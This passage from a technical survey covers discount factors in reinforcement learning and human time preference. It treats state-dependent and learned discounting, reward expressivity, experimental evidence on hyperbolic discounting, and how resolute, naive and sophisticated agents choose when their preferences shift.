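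The two factors do not depend on comparing a start on the high path with a start on the middle path. The 0.5 means that an agent on the high path is indifferent between waiting one step before it descends and tossing a coin between descending now and never descending. All three options start on the high path. One might still object to comparing different starts, because an agent on the high path never gets to choose between them. Pitis admits that such comparisons are partly hypothetical and justifies them from the position of a designer who is unsure which state the agent will be in.

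### The right best policy and the wrong order below it

The fixed-γ model of the cliff still gets the best behaviour right, which is to descend at once. Pitis proves that this is always possible. Let $U^*(s)$ be the utility of the best policy from state $s$, and $U^*(s,a)$ the utility of taking action $a$ first and then following the best policy. Choose any γ from 0 up to but not including 1, and set the reward to

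$$R(s,a) = U^*(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[U^*(s')\big].$$

Adding the discounted value of the next state gives back $U^*(s,a)$, so $U^*$ solves the Bellman equation of the new model. The model therefore has the correct best policy and the correct value for it. Pitis calls this model the optimizing MDP, and there is exactly one for each γ. Even γ = 0 works, because the reward for each action is then $U^*(s,a)$ itself, which includes the value of everything that follows under the best policy.

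The construction uses only what happens if the agent behaves optimally from the next step on, so it can misjudge policies that keep making mistakes. For a policy that stays in one state for ever, the general formula in the paper reduces to

$$\text{true loss} = \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\Gamma} \times \text{loss in the model},$$

where both losses are measured against the best policy from that state. In the model, staying on the high path loses 100 (70 instead of −30), and so does staying on the middle path (80 instead of −20). The true losses are 20 and 80.

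The difference does not affect an agent that finds the optimal policy, but it may affect one that falls short. Suppose an agent on the high path has learned to jump to the middle but never manages the second jump. In the model, jumping is better than staying put, because −2 + 0.9 × (−20) = −20 is greater than −30. But under one set of rewards and discount factors that Pitis gives for the designer's preferences, jumping and getting stuck is worth −2, while staying put is worth 50. Pitis suggests that for complicated goals every agent may be stuck with suboptimal policies, in which case the ranking of those policies is what matters.

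### Factors above one

The axioms require Γ to be positive but do not cap it at 1. Suppose that staying on the high path becomes risky, so that half the time the agent trips and slides to the middle path. Let Γ for this action be 1.2, keep the reward at 25, and let the agent descend at once if it trips, which is worth 80. The utility $U$ of trying to stay on the high path satisfies

$$U = 25 + 1.2\,(0.5\,U + 0.5 \times 80),$$

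so $U$ = 182.5. An agent that never tripped would collect an infinite total, but this has probability zero. The chance of staying up for $n$ steps is $0.5^n$ and the weight after $n$ steps is $1.2^n$, so their product, $0.6^n$, shrinks to nothing.

Richard Meyer and Larry Epstein had earlier derived almost the same equation but concluded that the factor can never exceed 1. As Pitis presents their argument, every conceivable sequence of states and actions has a utility, and these utilities are bounded. If a step had a factor above 1, its reward would have to be zero, because otherwise repeating the step forever would give an infinite total. But adding that step repeatedly to the start of any sequence with non-zero utility would multiply the utility by the same factor each time, so it would eventually exceed any bound.

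Pitis replies that many of these sequences cannot occur, and a chess program need not evaluate a game in which White plays the same pawn move forever. This is convincing for a step that can happen only once or twice, but less so for the tripping agent, because lucky runs can have any finite length and their totals have no upper limit. Someone who requires bounded utility for every possible history could reject that example and still accept a discount factor above 1 elsewhere.

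If an agent can repeat an action in the same state indefinitely, horizon continuity already requires the factor to be below 1, although consistency alone would allow a factor of exactly 1. With a factor of 1 or more, the difference between two policies that the agent might switch to after $n$ repetitions would not fade as $n$ grows.

Economists use discount factors above 1. *Dynamic Programming with State-Dependent Discounting* (Stachurski and Zhang, 2019) cites a study of government spending in which a shock raises the factor to 1.02, and explains that such shocks help modellers push interest rates down to zero. Varying discount factors also help explain inequality. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) describes models in which more patient households accumulate more assets, which matches the observed concentration of wealth.

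Stachurski and Zhang replace the requirement that the factor be below 1 at every step with a condition they call eventual discounting. For some number of steps $n$, the expected product of the next $n$ factors must be below 1 from every starting state. For example, if the factor alternates between 1.02 and 0.9, one update of the value estimates can increase the largest error by 2%, but two updates shrink it to at most 0.918 of its original size. Under this condition and some regularity assumptions, they prove that an optimal policy exists, that its value satisfies the Bellman equation and that repeated updates converge to that value. Their main results apply when the factor depends on conditions the agent cannot influence, so they do not cover cases like the cliff, where the agent's choices determine it.

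### Factors that end an episode

In *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, White (2016) made the discount factor variable for a practical reason: she wanted to describe the environment separately from the task, so that one environment could serve many tasks. Her factor $\gamma(s,a,s')$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the current state, the action and the next state. A reward's weight is the product of the factors for the transitions before it.

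A discount factor of 0 ends an episode. In White's example, an agent walks along a chain of three states, and stepping right from the third ends the episode and returns the agent to the first. White sets the factor for that transition to 0, whereas designers often add an artificial final state. Attaching the factor of 0 to the first state would not work, because it would also end the episode when the agent steps left from the second state to the first.

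She also tested factors close to 0, using a simulated taxi that receives a penalty for every step and every turn. The penalty for a turn doubles with a passenger on board. With a factor of 0 at the pickup, the taxi took the route with the fewest turns to the passenger but had to make more turns afterwards, for a total of −8. With a factor of 0.1 at the pickup and 0.99 elsewhere, it approached from a better direction and scored −7.7. When she assigned the factor of 0 to the state of being at the pickup point with the passenger, the taxi circled that point forever, because each return to it cut off later penalties.

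The first of these taxis is mildly time-inconsistent. Before the pickup it gives no weight to the rest of the journey, and after the pickup it gives weight only to that. Pitis's axioms exclude this, because dynamic consistency requires Γ to be strictly positive. A factor of 0 is harmless at a true ending, where nothing of value to the agent follows.

### Learning the factor

Designers usually don't have a list of discount factors for the different states. *AdaGamma* trains a small neural network to choose a factor, γ, between 0.900 and 0.999 for each state while the agent learns. The agent's prediction error is the gap between its estimate for the current state and a target, which is the reward plus γ times its estimate for the next state. A network trained in the obvious way, to reduce this error, can do so by lowering γ, because the target then depends less on the uncertain estimate for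 the next state. In a simulated navigation task, this training method produced nearly the same factor for every state, with a mean of 0.911 and a standard deviation of 0.0014.

The paper's solution is to choose the factor so that the one-step target matches the multi-step return, calculated with a separate discount that the network cannot directly change. The factor then averaged 0.971, with a standard deviation of 0.022.

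In a task where a simulated humanoid learns to walk, adding this method to a standard algorithm, soft actor-critic, raised the average score from 5,371 to 6,908. A simpler rule that adjusts a single factor shared by all states reached 6,606, so most of the improvement did not require different factors in different states. On a four-legged robot, the score rose from 3,101 to 4,130, but the standard deviations over five runs were 748 and 1,155. A four-week trial with about a million users of JD Logistics, a Chinese delivery company, compared two versions of a coupon recommendation system. *AdaGamma*, co-written by staff of the parent company JD.com, reports that the version with learned factors generated more orders per user at almost the same overall discount to customers.

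These learned factors help the agent estimate values. They are not preferences in Pitis's sense, because the experiments measure the agent's performance by an outside standard, such as its score or the number of orders. The paper proves convergence only for a small, fully known problem with factors that stay fixed, and it does not claim that variable factors are better in every MDP.

### What a reward can express

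Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) take up the same question in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward. They ask which preferences make it true when the reward is Markov, meaning it depends only on the current step. Their agent ranks finite histories of observations and actions, and lotteries over them, whereas Pitis's agent ranks states paired with policies.

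To the usual expected-utility axioms they add one that they call temporal γ-indifference. Let $x$ be a single transition, let $A$ and $B$ be histories or lotteries over them, and write $x \cdot A$ for $x$ followed by $A$. The axiom requires the agent to be indifferent between

$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(x)}\,(x \cdot A) + \tfrac{\gamma(x)}{1+\gamma(x)}\,B \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(x)}\,(x \cdot B) + \tfrac{\gamma(x)}{1+\gamma(x)}\,A,$$

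where the fractions are probabilities and γ(x) lies between 0 and 1. In terms of utility, this means

$$u(x \cdot A) - u(x \cdot B) = \gamma(x)\,\big(u(A) - u(B)\big).$$

Putting $x$ first shrinks the utility difference between $A$ and $B$ by the factor $\gamma(x)$, whatever $A$ and $B$ are. If $B$ is the empty history, with utility 0, the equation becomes $u(x \cdot A) = r(x) + \gamma(x)\,u(A)$, where the reward $r(x)$ is the utility of $x$ alone. Preferences have this form if and only if they satisfy the expected-utility axioms and temporal γ-indifference (the Markov reward theorem).

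A constant factor is again a special case. Bowling and colleagues also show that, if γ(x) may take any non-negative value, the new axiom follows from the simpler condition that putting the same transition in front of two histories never changes their ranking. The cap at 1 is an extra assumption here too. They allow γ(x) = 1 at every step, even in tasks that never end, because they prefer the policy whose expected sum is larger from some point onwards, which doesn't require the sums to be finite. By that test, running the machine gently is better than running it hard, because its expected sum is larger from the third step on.

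Some goals cannot be expressed in this framework. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that passes through two states with the same two actions in each, and must take a different action in each state. Both ways of doing this are acceptable. If a Markov reward makes both optimal, each action is optimal in each state, so taking the same action twice is also optimal. For a similar reason, no Markov reward can express the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid.

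Abel and colleagues prove that some tasks cannot be expressed by any combination of reward and constant γ. According to Bowling and colleagues, the two-action task cannot be expressed even if the factor varies, because the first action changes which second action is better, and this violates their axiom. The usual remedy is to include the earlier action in the state. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward, or shows that none exists, for any finite environment and task of the kinds they study. When they generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, almost every setting they tried included some sets that no reward could express.

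### Rewriting the reward

Adding information to the state can also remove the need for unusual discounting. Suppose a designer wants to weight the reward at step $t$ by $d(t)$, counted from a fixed start, but has software that accepts only a constant γ. If the state includes the date, the designer can multiply each reward by $d(t)/\gamma^t$. The software then computes

$$\sum_t \gamma^t \cdot \frac{d(t)}{\gamma^t}\, r_t = \sum_t d(t)\, r_t,$$

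which is what the designer wanted. This works for any list of weights fixed at the start, including the average of two people's exponential weights, which a later section discusses.

For hyperbolic weights with $k = 1$ and γ = 0.9, the reward multiplier is about 3.8 at step 50, 373 at step 100 and 1.5 × 10²⁰ at step 500. Rewards this large are hard to learn from. The total is also no longer guaranteed to be finite, because the hyperbolic weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on add up to infinity.

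State-dependent factors can be absorbed in the same way if the state records the product of the factors so far. Each reward is then multiplied by that product and divided by $\gamma^t$. On the high path of the cliff, the reward of 25 becomes 25 × (0.5/0.9)^t, and with γ = 0.9 the discounted total is 50, as the designer intended. The three-state model failed because its states did not record this product. Bowling and colleagues point out that if the reward may depend on the entire history, the expected-utility axioms alone are enough. Each step's reward is then the change in the utility of the history so far, although calculating it may require remembering the entire past.

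None of this reproduces a sliding hyperbolic preference. In the choice between \$100 on day 30 and \$110 on day 31, rewriting the rewards as above turns the \$100 into a reward of 76.1 and the \$110 into 90.1. On day 0 the agent plans to wait, as a hyperbolic agent would. On day 30 it compares 76.1 with 0.9 × 90.1 = 81.1 and still waits, whereas the hyperbolic agent takes the \$100.

A sliding agent restarts its discount curve each day, so the relative weights it gives the two payments change between day 0 and day 30. Each payment has only one rewritten reward, so no single pair of rewards can match the weights on both days. A designer could write a reward that makes taking the \$100 on day 30 optimal, but an agent with that reward would already have planned on day 0 to take it. It would not expect to change its mind, so it would have no reason to pay for a way to commit itself in advance.

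## How people weigh delayed rewards

Many experiments suggest that people have something like the sliding hyperbolic preferences that rewriting the rewards cannot reproduce. In 1981 the economist Richard Thaler asked people how much they would want in a month, a year or ten years in place of \$15 now. According to Frederick and colleagues, the median answers were \$20, \$50 and \$100. With continuous compounding, these answers imply annual discount rates of 345%, 120% and 19%. Someone who applied the one-month rate throughout would have asked for about \$470 after a year and about \$15 quadrillion after ten.

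### Three curves and the evidence for them

The hyperbolic curve, $d(t) = 1/(1+kt)$, describes a falling discount rate with a single number $k$. Frederick and colleagues trace the formula to Richard Herrnstein (1981) and James Mazur (1987), who both studied choice in animals. Economists more often use quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which puts one extra penalty β on everything that is not immediate:

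$$d(0) = 1, \qquad d(t) = \beta\gamma^t \quad \text{for } t \ge 1.$$

The first step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by βγ, and every later step multiplies it by γ. Economists call this present bias when β is below 1. Phelps and Pollak introduced the formula in 1968 to study how generations care about each other, and Jon Elster applied it to individuals in 1979.

David Laibson made the model popular in the 1990s with his work on saving. In his 1997 paper, people with present bias spend more than they earlier planned to, and can limit this by putting their wealth in a house or another asset that is hard to sell. Later simulations by Laibson and others used the model to explain why the same households have large retirement savings, little ready cash and high credit-card debt.

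The table compares the three curves with Thaler's results. The weight of a delay is \$15 divided by the amount people asked for. All three curves match the answers at one year, and the quasi-hyperbolic curve, which has two parameters, also matches them at one month.

| Delay | Thaler's answers | Exponential (γ = 0.905 per month) | Hyperbolic (k = 0.194 per month) | Quasi-hyperbolic (β = 0.815, γ = 0.920 per month) |
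|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| 1 year | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 10 years | 0.15 | 0.000006 | 0.04 | 0.00004 |

For a ten-year wait, the exponential curve implies a demand for about \$2.5 million, the quasi-hyperbolic curve about \$400,000 and the hyperbolic curve \$365. People asked for \$100. The hyperbola is much the closest, but it still falls too fast. (These weights assume that \$100 is worth exactly ten times as much to people as \$10. If extra dollars matter less as the sum grows, the true weights on delayed money are higher.)

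Kirby (1997) and several other studies found that hyperbolas fit people's answers better than exponentials. Green, Fristoe and Myerson (1994) and others found preference reversals like the one between \$100 and \$110, and other researchers have found them in pigeons. Frederick and colleagues point out that these studies compared choices between near rewards with choices between distant ones, without waiting for the distant ones to come close. In Halevy's terms, they show only that preferences are not stationary.

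Frederick and colleagues also compared discount rates across published studies. Studies with longer delays found lower rates overall, but among those with average delays of more than a year, the correlation between delay and discount factor was almost exactly zero. This fits a hyperbola, whose discount rate keeps falling, less well than a curve whose rate drops once early on and then stays constant.

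Even the falling rate may be partly an effect of how researchers ask the question. Daniel Read (2001) asked people about a two-year delay and about each of the three eight-month intervals within it. The discount rate was roughly equal across the three intervals rather than declining, but people discounted more over the three combined than over the two years as a whole. For example, someone might reduce a sum to 80% of its value for each eight months, which compounds to 51%, but reduce it to only 60% for two years at once. No discount function can produce this, because the weight at two years divided by the weight now must equal the product of the ratios for the three intervals. Read called the pattern subadditive discounting. Since most experiments measure every delay from the present, it can look just like hyperbolic discounting.

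### Departures that no discount function captures

A discount function depends only on delay, but people's discount rates also depend on the size of the amount and whether it is a gain or a loss. In Thaler's study, people were on average indifferent between \$15 now and \$60 in a year, \$250 now and \$350 in a year, and \$3,000 now and \$4,000 in a year. The implied annual discount rates are 139%, 34% and 29%. (Frederick and colleagues give the \$60 figure here but report it as \$50 when describing how Thaler varied the delay.) People also discount losses less than gains. When Thaler asked what they would pay to postpone a traffic fine, the implied rates were much lower than for money they expected to receive. In many other studies, a substantial share of people preferred to take a loss immediately rather than later.

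How much people value avoiding a delay also depends on when they expected to get the reward. George Loewenstein (1988) found that people who expected to get a video recorder in a year would pay an average of \$54 to have it immediately, while people who expected it immediately wanted \$126 to wait a year.

One response keeps the discount function but changes how outcomes are valued. Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (1992) proposed that people respond to differences between amounts as well as to ratios. Someone who is indifferent between \$10 now and \$20 in a year may then prefer \$200 in a year to \$100 now, because the ratio is the same but the difference is ten times larger. This explains why people discount large sums less, even if the weight on a delay is the same for every amount.

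Exponential discounting has more difficulty explaining preferences about sequences of events. Gretchen Chapman (2000) described to people series of headaches with the same total pain, which either eased or got worse over periods from an hour to twenty years. For every period, between 82% and 92% of people preferred the pain to ease. Ordinary discounting implies that they should prefer it to get worse, since it gives less weight to later pain. A discount factor above 1 would fit these answers, but it would not explain why similar people demand extra money for waiting.

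Loewenstein and Prelec (1993) asked people to plan five Saturday evenings. When the only treat was a French dinner, 89% preferred to have it on the third Saturday rather than the first. When both plans also included a lobster dinner on the fifth Saturday, the share fell to 51%. If a plan's value were a weighted sum of the values of its evenings, the lobster dinner would add the same amount to both plans and could not affect which is better. People seem to want to spread treats out, which makes the value of one evening depend on what happens on the others.

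### Money and effort

It is hard to test impatience with money, because someone who takes \$100 today can spend it later. In *Working over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015) avoided this problem by asking people to decide when to do unpleasant work, and ran a companion experiment with payments. They followed people over time to compare their plans with their later choices. They found very little inconsistency in choices about money and considerably more in choices about work. People with more present bias about work were also more likely to want a device that bound them to a plan.

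In a later effort experiment, Reddinger (2025) had workers divide about thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks. They chose once two days before the workday and again when the work was about to start. Present bias was far greater when the choice was certain to take effect. Many experiments carry out only one of a participant's decisions, picked at random, so they may underestimate how tempted people are to put off work they would otherwise definitely have to do now.

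### Differences between people and countries

*Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) is the largest survey of patience, covering about 80,000 people in 76 countries, typically about 1,000 in each. These countries have about 90% of the world's population. Interviewers offered people a series of hypothetical choices between money now and more money later, and asked them to rate their own willingness to wait. The researchers chose these questions because the answers had best predicted behaviour in experiments with real payments.

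Many of the most patient populations were in Europe and the English-speaking world, and richer countries were more patient on average. Within countries, patient people were more likely to save and had more education. Preferences varied more within countries than between them. *Universal time preference* (2021) combined several international studies into one index, which correlated at 0.89 with this survey's patience scores across the 76 countries. The ranking of countries therefore looks fairly stable, although such an index will partly agree with any study used to build it.

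A patience score measures how much people discount but not which curve they follow. In *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022) tested 13,629 people in 61 countries for several of the departures described above. Participants first chose between roughly a tenth of the local monthly household income now and 10% more in a year (\$500 or \$550 in the United States). Those who took the \$500 were then offered up to \$750 in a year, and those who chose to wait were offered as little as \$505. Other questions covered losses, sums ten times larger and choices between two future payments.

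Discounting appeared in every country, and so did each of the five departures from exponential discounting: present bias, subadditive discounting, and differences in discounting between large and small amounts, between gains and losses, and between delaying an outcome and speeding it up. About 54% of participants showed at least one departure. The most common was the difference between gains and losses, at 40.1%, while 13.8% discounted larger sums less and 10.7% discounted subadditively. The short questionnaire could easily miss a departure, since someone who always takes the earlier money never reverses a preference.

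Countries' average discounting scores ranged from 7.1 in Japan to 14.1 in Argentina, on a scale from 0 to 19. Differences between countries accounted for at most 20% of the variation in this score and 2% to 8% of the variation in the individual departures.

Circumstances explain some of the remaining variation. People with more financial assets discounted less, except for the very wealthiest, and discounting was slightly stronger in poorer and more unequal countries. A person's income relative to the local median did not predict the score. Inflation had a stronger effect, especially when extreme, possibly because it reduces what a later payment can buy. If prices rise by 50% in a year, \$550 next year buys what \$367 buys today, so someone who takes \$500 now is not necessarily impatient. All the choices were hypothetical, and Ruggeri and colleagues warn that some of the national samples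 were less representative than others.

### Why choices look hyperbolic

These patterns could come from present bias, in which people really do give extra weight to what happens now. They could also come from risk. Suppose a person discounts exponentially but believes that any delayed payment has a 10% chance of never arriving, however long the delay. The payment is then worth $0.9\,\gamma^t$ times its size, which is quasi-hyperbolic discounting with β = 0.9. The person's choices would look present-biased although only the risk is unusual. (A later section derives a full hyperbola from uncertainty about risk.)

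A third possibility is that people find delayed sums hard to evaluate. *Complexity and Time* (Enke, Graeber and Oprea, 2024) tested this with tasks that use the arithmetic of discounting without the delay. Instead of valuing "\$50 in 12 months", participants valued \$50 "shrunk" by 4% twelve times, which the experimenters would pay immediately. The right answer is \$50 × 0.96¹², or \$30.64, regardless of a participant's time preferences.

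The 500 participants did both kinds of task and made much the same errors in each. They put too little value on sums that shrank a few times and too much on sums that shrank many times. In the real delay tasks, implied annual impatience fell by 5.6 percentage points for each extra year. In the tasks without delay, it fell by 4.8 points for each extra twelve shrinkings, or 86% as much. A standard quasi-hyperbolic model fitted to the answers from these tasks gave β = 0.85, even though they involved no waiting. People's errors in one kind of task also predicted their choices in the other, with a correlation of 0.34.

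In a separate experiment with delayed payments, 645 people said how sure they were of each valuation and repeated some choices. When people were sure and consistent, impatience fell with delay only a tenth as fast as when they were unsure or inconsistent. Enke and colleagues conclude that valuation errors cause at least 90% of the decline. This comparison alone can't establish that, because people who are confident about such choices may also have different attitudes to time. But uncertainty was also linked to a faster decline when the researchers compared each person's more and less certain decisions. Choices also became more hyperbolic when the payments or dates were written as arithmetic problems to solve under time pressure.

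Risk is a poor explanation for these results. The experimenters told people facing hypothetical delays to assume that payment was certain. In another experiment, they put real food-delivery vouchers into participants' accounts within ten hours and varied only when the vouchers could be used, and the choices still looked hyperbolic.

Some present bias remained. When the experimenters moved both payments four to six months into the future without changing the gap between them, implied annual impatience fell by about 3 to 4 percentage points. The equivalent change in the tasks without delay had the opposite effect, so errors in valuation are an unlikely cause. The abstract of the version published in 2025 also limits its claim about mistakes to discount rates "over money", which is compatible with the much stronger present bias that Augenblick and colleagues found over effort.

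In effort experiments, optimism is a rival explanation to present bias. Breig, Gibson and Shrader found that present bias alone could not explain why people failed to keep to their plans, and that optimism fitted the results. If people put off work because they are too optimistic about what they will do later, a record of their past choices should help them plan better. Breig and colleagues suggest that such a record can reduce procrastination, and that optimism may explain why few people accept offers to commit themselves in advance.

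### Whether people would endorse the curve

People may not endorse the discount curve that best predicts their choices. The case for treating hyperbolic choices as errors is strongest for money, because participants who undervalued a sum in the tasks without delay lost money. Enke and colleagues infer that someone who wanted to discount exponentially would still make hyperbolic choices, and that policy should reduce such errors instead of accommodating them. In *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice*, Enke and Graeber report that people who worry about making mistakes are twice as likely to follow an expert's advice to be more patient, which suggests that they see their impatience as something to correct.

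People also restrict their own future choices. Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch (2002) let one group of executive students at MIT set their own deadlines for three papers, with a 1% penalty for each day late. The students could have set all three deadlines at the end of term without penalty and still finished earlier, but many chose earlier deadlines. Students who did not space their deadlines evenly did worse in the course than those with evenly spaced deadlines.

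Frederick and colleagues argue that many departures from exponential discounting count as anomalies only by comparison with a model that we have no compelling reason to think is right. People who see the pattern in their own choices do not usually think they have made a mistake. For example, Frederick and Read (2002) found that the gap between discount rates for \$10 and \$1,000 was larger when people judged the two sums in close succession than when they judged them separately. If people thought the rates should be equal, we would expect the gap to shrink when they judged the sums close together.

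In a study by Loewenstein and Nachum Sicherman (1991), most people chose a salary that rose from \$23,000 to \$27,000 over one that fell from \$27,000 to \$23,000. People still preferred the rising salary after the researchers explained that with the falling one they could save and invest the early money and spend more in every year. They may have doubted that they would save, in which case they were allowing for a weakness rather than endorsing it.

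Derek Parfit argued that it need not be irrational to care less about one's distant future self, because a person's hopes, plans and ideals change over time, leaving that self less closely connected to the present one. Frederick (2002) found no relation between people's discount rates and how similar they felt to their past and future selves. This result does not refute Parfit's claim, which is about what people may reasonably do. But his argument supports a discount function that follows the loss of connection, and it is hard to see why much of that loss should happen between today and tomorrow.

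Much of this evidence concerns things other than present bias. The people who stood by their choices defended discounting different amounts at different rates and preferring rising salaries. The tasks without delay show errors in valuing money, but are little help in explaining why someone postpones unpleasant work when the time comes to do it.

The best evidence that this remaining present bias is a mistake is that people try to prevent it. Strotz's objection applies here, because a student's deadline shows only that they disapproved of delaying the work when they set it. The week before the deadline, they may disagree because they would rather do something else. Evidence of an error would be more convincing if the person rejected the choice both in advance and at the time, or if the choice rested on a false belief, such as expecting more free time next week.

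## How an agent can choose when its preferences shift

Whether or not present bias is a mistake, a person who has it, or a program that discounts the same way, still has to decide what to do. The policy that is best by today's preferences may not be best by tomorrow's, so "the optimal policy" is ambiguous.

### Joining a gym

Skalse and Abate illustrate this with an agent that discounts by $d(t) = 1/(1+t)$ and is deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1. At the next step the agent can exercise, for a reward of −16, or go home for nothing. Exercising brings a reward of 30 one step later. At the start, the full plan is worth

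$$-1 - \frac{16}{2} + \frac{30}{3} = 1,$$

which beats going straight home. Once the agent has joined, however, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home is worth 0.

Skalse and Abate define three ways an agent can respond when its preferences shift. A resolute agent chooses the plan that is best by its initial preferences and sticks to it. A naive agent works out a new best plan at every step and takes that plan's first action, without considering that it may later abandon the rest. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will do later and chooses the best action given that prediction.

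| Agent | What it does | Value at the start | Value of what follows at the second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Joins and exercises | 1 | −1 |
| Naive | Joins and goes home | −1 | 0 |
| Sophisticated | Goes home without joining | 0 | 0 |

Possamaï (2026), in *Here, there and everywhere*, makes the same distinction for continuous time, under the names precommitment, naivety and sophistication.

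With a constant γ, the three agents would behave alike. The full plan would be worth −1 + γ(−16 + 30γ), where −16 + 30γ is the value of exercising after joining. If the plan is worth starting, this value must be positive, so the agent will also want to finish it. Skalse and Abate prove that under exponential discounting, the resolute, naive and sophisticated policies are exactly the optimal ones.

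The naive agent does worst here because it pays for a membership and never uses it. The procrastinating agent in the simulation by Lamont and colleagues was also naive. It collected a reward of 792 over 200 steps, while the far-sighted policy it kept planning to adopt would have collected 33,000.

### Policies that need a clock, and policies that tie

Skalse and Abate call a task episodic if it is certain to end within a fixed number of steps. They prove that every such task has a deterministic policy of each of the three kinds, whatever the discount function.

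A resolute policy may have to keep track of time. Suppose an agent comes to a fork where it can take a reward of 2 immediately or 3 one step later. If it started at the fork, it should take the 2, because the delayed 3 is worth 3/2, or 1.5. If it started two steps earlier, the options were worth 2/3 and 3/4 at the start, so it must wait for the 3. The state is the same in both cases, but the right action depends on when the agent started. Naive and sophisticated agents don't have this problem, since they evaluate the fork from the present. In episodic tasks, they always have a stationary policy.

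Sophisticated policies have a different difficulty. We can find such a policy by settling the last choice first and working backwards, but the way a later tie is broken can affect earlier choices. In another of Skalse and Abate's examples, the agent can take a reward of 1/2 now or move on. If it moves on, it can take 1 at the next step or 2 one step after that. When it gets there, both options are worth 1, so either is acceptable. From the start, however, the reward of 1 is worth 1/2 and the reward of 2 is worth 2/3.

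One sophisticated policy is therefore to move on and wait for the 2. Another is to take the 1/2 at once, because if the agent moved on it would take the 1, which is worth no more than the 1/2 at the first choice. But an agent that tosses a coin between these policies at each choice is not sophisticated. For this agent, moving on is worth 7/12, the average of its values under the two policies (2/3 and 1/2), yet half the time the agent takes the 1/2. Under exponential discounting, by contrast, an agent can always mix optimal policies without loss.

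Skalse and Abate get a unique policy by requiring the agent to choose between tied actions with equal probability. This convention does not resolve the conflict. In the example, it gives the agent a value of 7/12 at the first step, although the agent could have had 2/3 without making its later self worse off.

### A game between successive selves

Strotz's example of brothers who take turns dividing the income from an estate suggests analysing sophisticated choice as a game whose players are the same agent at different times. Strotz called the sophisticated approach "the strategy of consistent planning", in which the agent rejects every plan it would not follow through and picks the best of the rest. *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth* (Phelps and Pollak, 1968) treats saving as a game between generations, none of which can bind the next.

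Lattimore and Hutter set up the game for agents in general. Each time step has one player, which controls only the action at that step and values the whole stream of rewards using that step's weights. A policy is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if, after any history, no player could do better by changing its own action while the others keep to the policy.

In their example, the first player gives weights of 2, 1 and 2 to rewards at the first three steps. The second player gives weights of 3 and 1 to rewards at the second and third steps. The first player can take 4 and end the game, which it values at 8, or take 1 and pass the move on. The second player can then take 3 immediately, or take 1 and receive 3 at the third step. The first player would prefer the second to wait, because it values that sequence at 2 + 1 + 6 = 9. But the second player values the immediate 3 at 9 and waiting at only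 6, so it would take the 3, an outcome the first player values at 2 + 3 = 5. In equilibrium, the first player therefore takes the 4.

If the tempting reward falls from 3 to 1, the second player prefers to wait, so the first player passes the move on and gets 9. Reducing a reward that the agent was never going to collect has changed its first action. This could not happen to an agent that maximises a single weighted sum, because making one rejected option worse would not make it choose another. Lattimore and Hutter use this example to prove that no fixed set of weights can reproduce every equilibrium policy.

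Lattimore and Hutter also prove that an equilibrium exists in games with no last step, as long as rewards far enough in the future stop mattering. Their agent with the two-step horizon, which would otherwise postpone its reward for ever, has two equilibria, one in which it stops at every odd step and one in which it stops at every even step. The player at step two waits for the larger reward if it expects the next player to stop. Otherwise it stops, because any later reward lies beyond its horizon. The agent collects 1/2 in the first equilibrium and 2/3 in the second, whereas it would get nothing by postponing for ever. The first player prefers the second equilibrium, but reaching it depends on the later players having the right expectations of each other. Lattimore and Hutter count this as another reason to build agents with consistent discounting.

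Whether an equilibrium requires randomising depends on what the agent can remember. Skalse and Abate describe an agent that can either take a reward of 1 or set off towards a reward of 100 that arrives 29 steps later. If it takes the 1, it returns to the same choice two steps later with probability 0.99, and otherwise the task ends. Setting off now is worth 100/30, or 3.33, while taking the small reward at every visit is worth only 3.01, so the agent should not always take the small reward. But if it would set off at the next visit, taking one small reward first is worth 1 + 0.99 × 100/32 = 4.09, so it should not set off now either.

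Skalse and Abate's conclusion that every sophisticated policy in this task must randomise holds only for stationary policies. An agent that counts its visits can avoid randomising by taking the small reward 33 times and setting off at the 34th visit, restarting the count if it ever fails to set off. At each of the first 33 visits, keeping to this schedule is worth at least 3.337, more than setting off. At the 34th, taking the small reward and restarting the count would be worth 3.326, less than setting off. This agrees with Lattimore and Hutter's theorem, since their agents may use their whole history.

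Most of the recent work looks for equilibria that depend only on the current state and date. Cao and Wang (2026), in *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization*, describe the game between selves as the standard approach, and report that such an equilibrium may not exist unless the agent randomises, even with finitely many states. They prove that a randomised one exists in a broad class of problems with infinitely many states. Finding an equilibrium is harder than finding an optimal policy. In one of their two-state examples, repeated policy updates alternate between two policies, although there is only one equilibrium. They note that most reinforcement learning algorithms for hyperbolic discounting aim for the resolute policy instead (the next section covers some of them). *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (2026) likewise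 reports very little progress on learning equilibria in continuous time.

### Paying to be bound

A sophisticated agent may do better by restricting its own later choices. Suppose the gym offers a contract that fines members 2 for missing the session. After joining, going home is worth −2 and exercising is worth −1, so the agent exercises and never pays the fine. The agent would not have used the membership without the contract, but with it the plan is worth 1 at the start, so the agent would pay up to 1 for the contract. A naive agent would pay nothing for it, because it expects to exercise anyway.

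When the session comes, the same sophisticated agent would pay up to 1 to escape the contract. Strotz expected such regret, because without it the commitment would have had no purpose. His examples of commitment include insurance policies and Christmas savings clubs with poor returns. He chose to receive his own salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, although he could have used the interest from being paid sooner.

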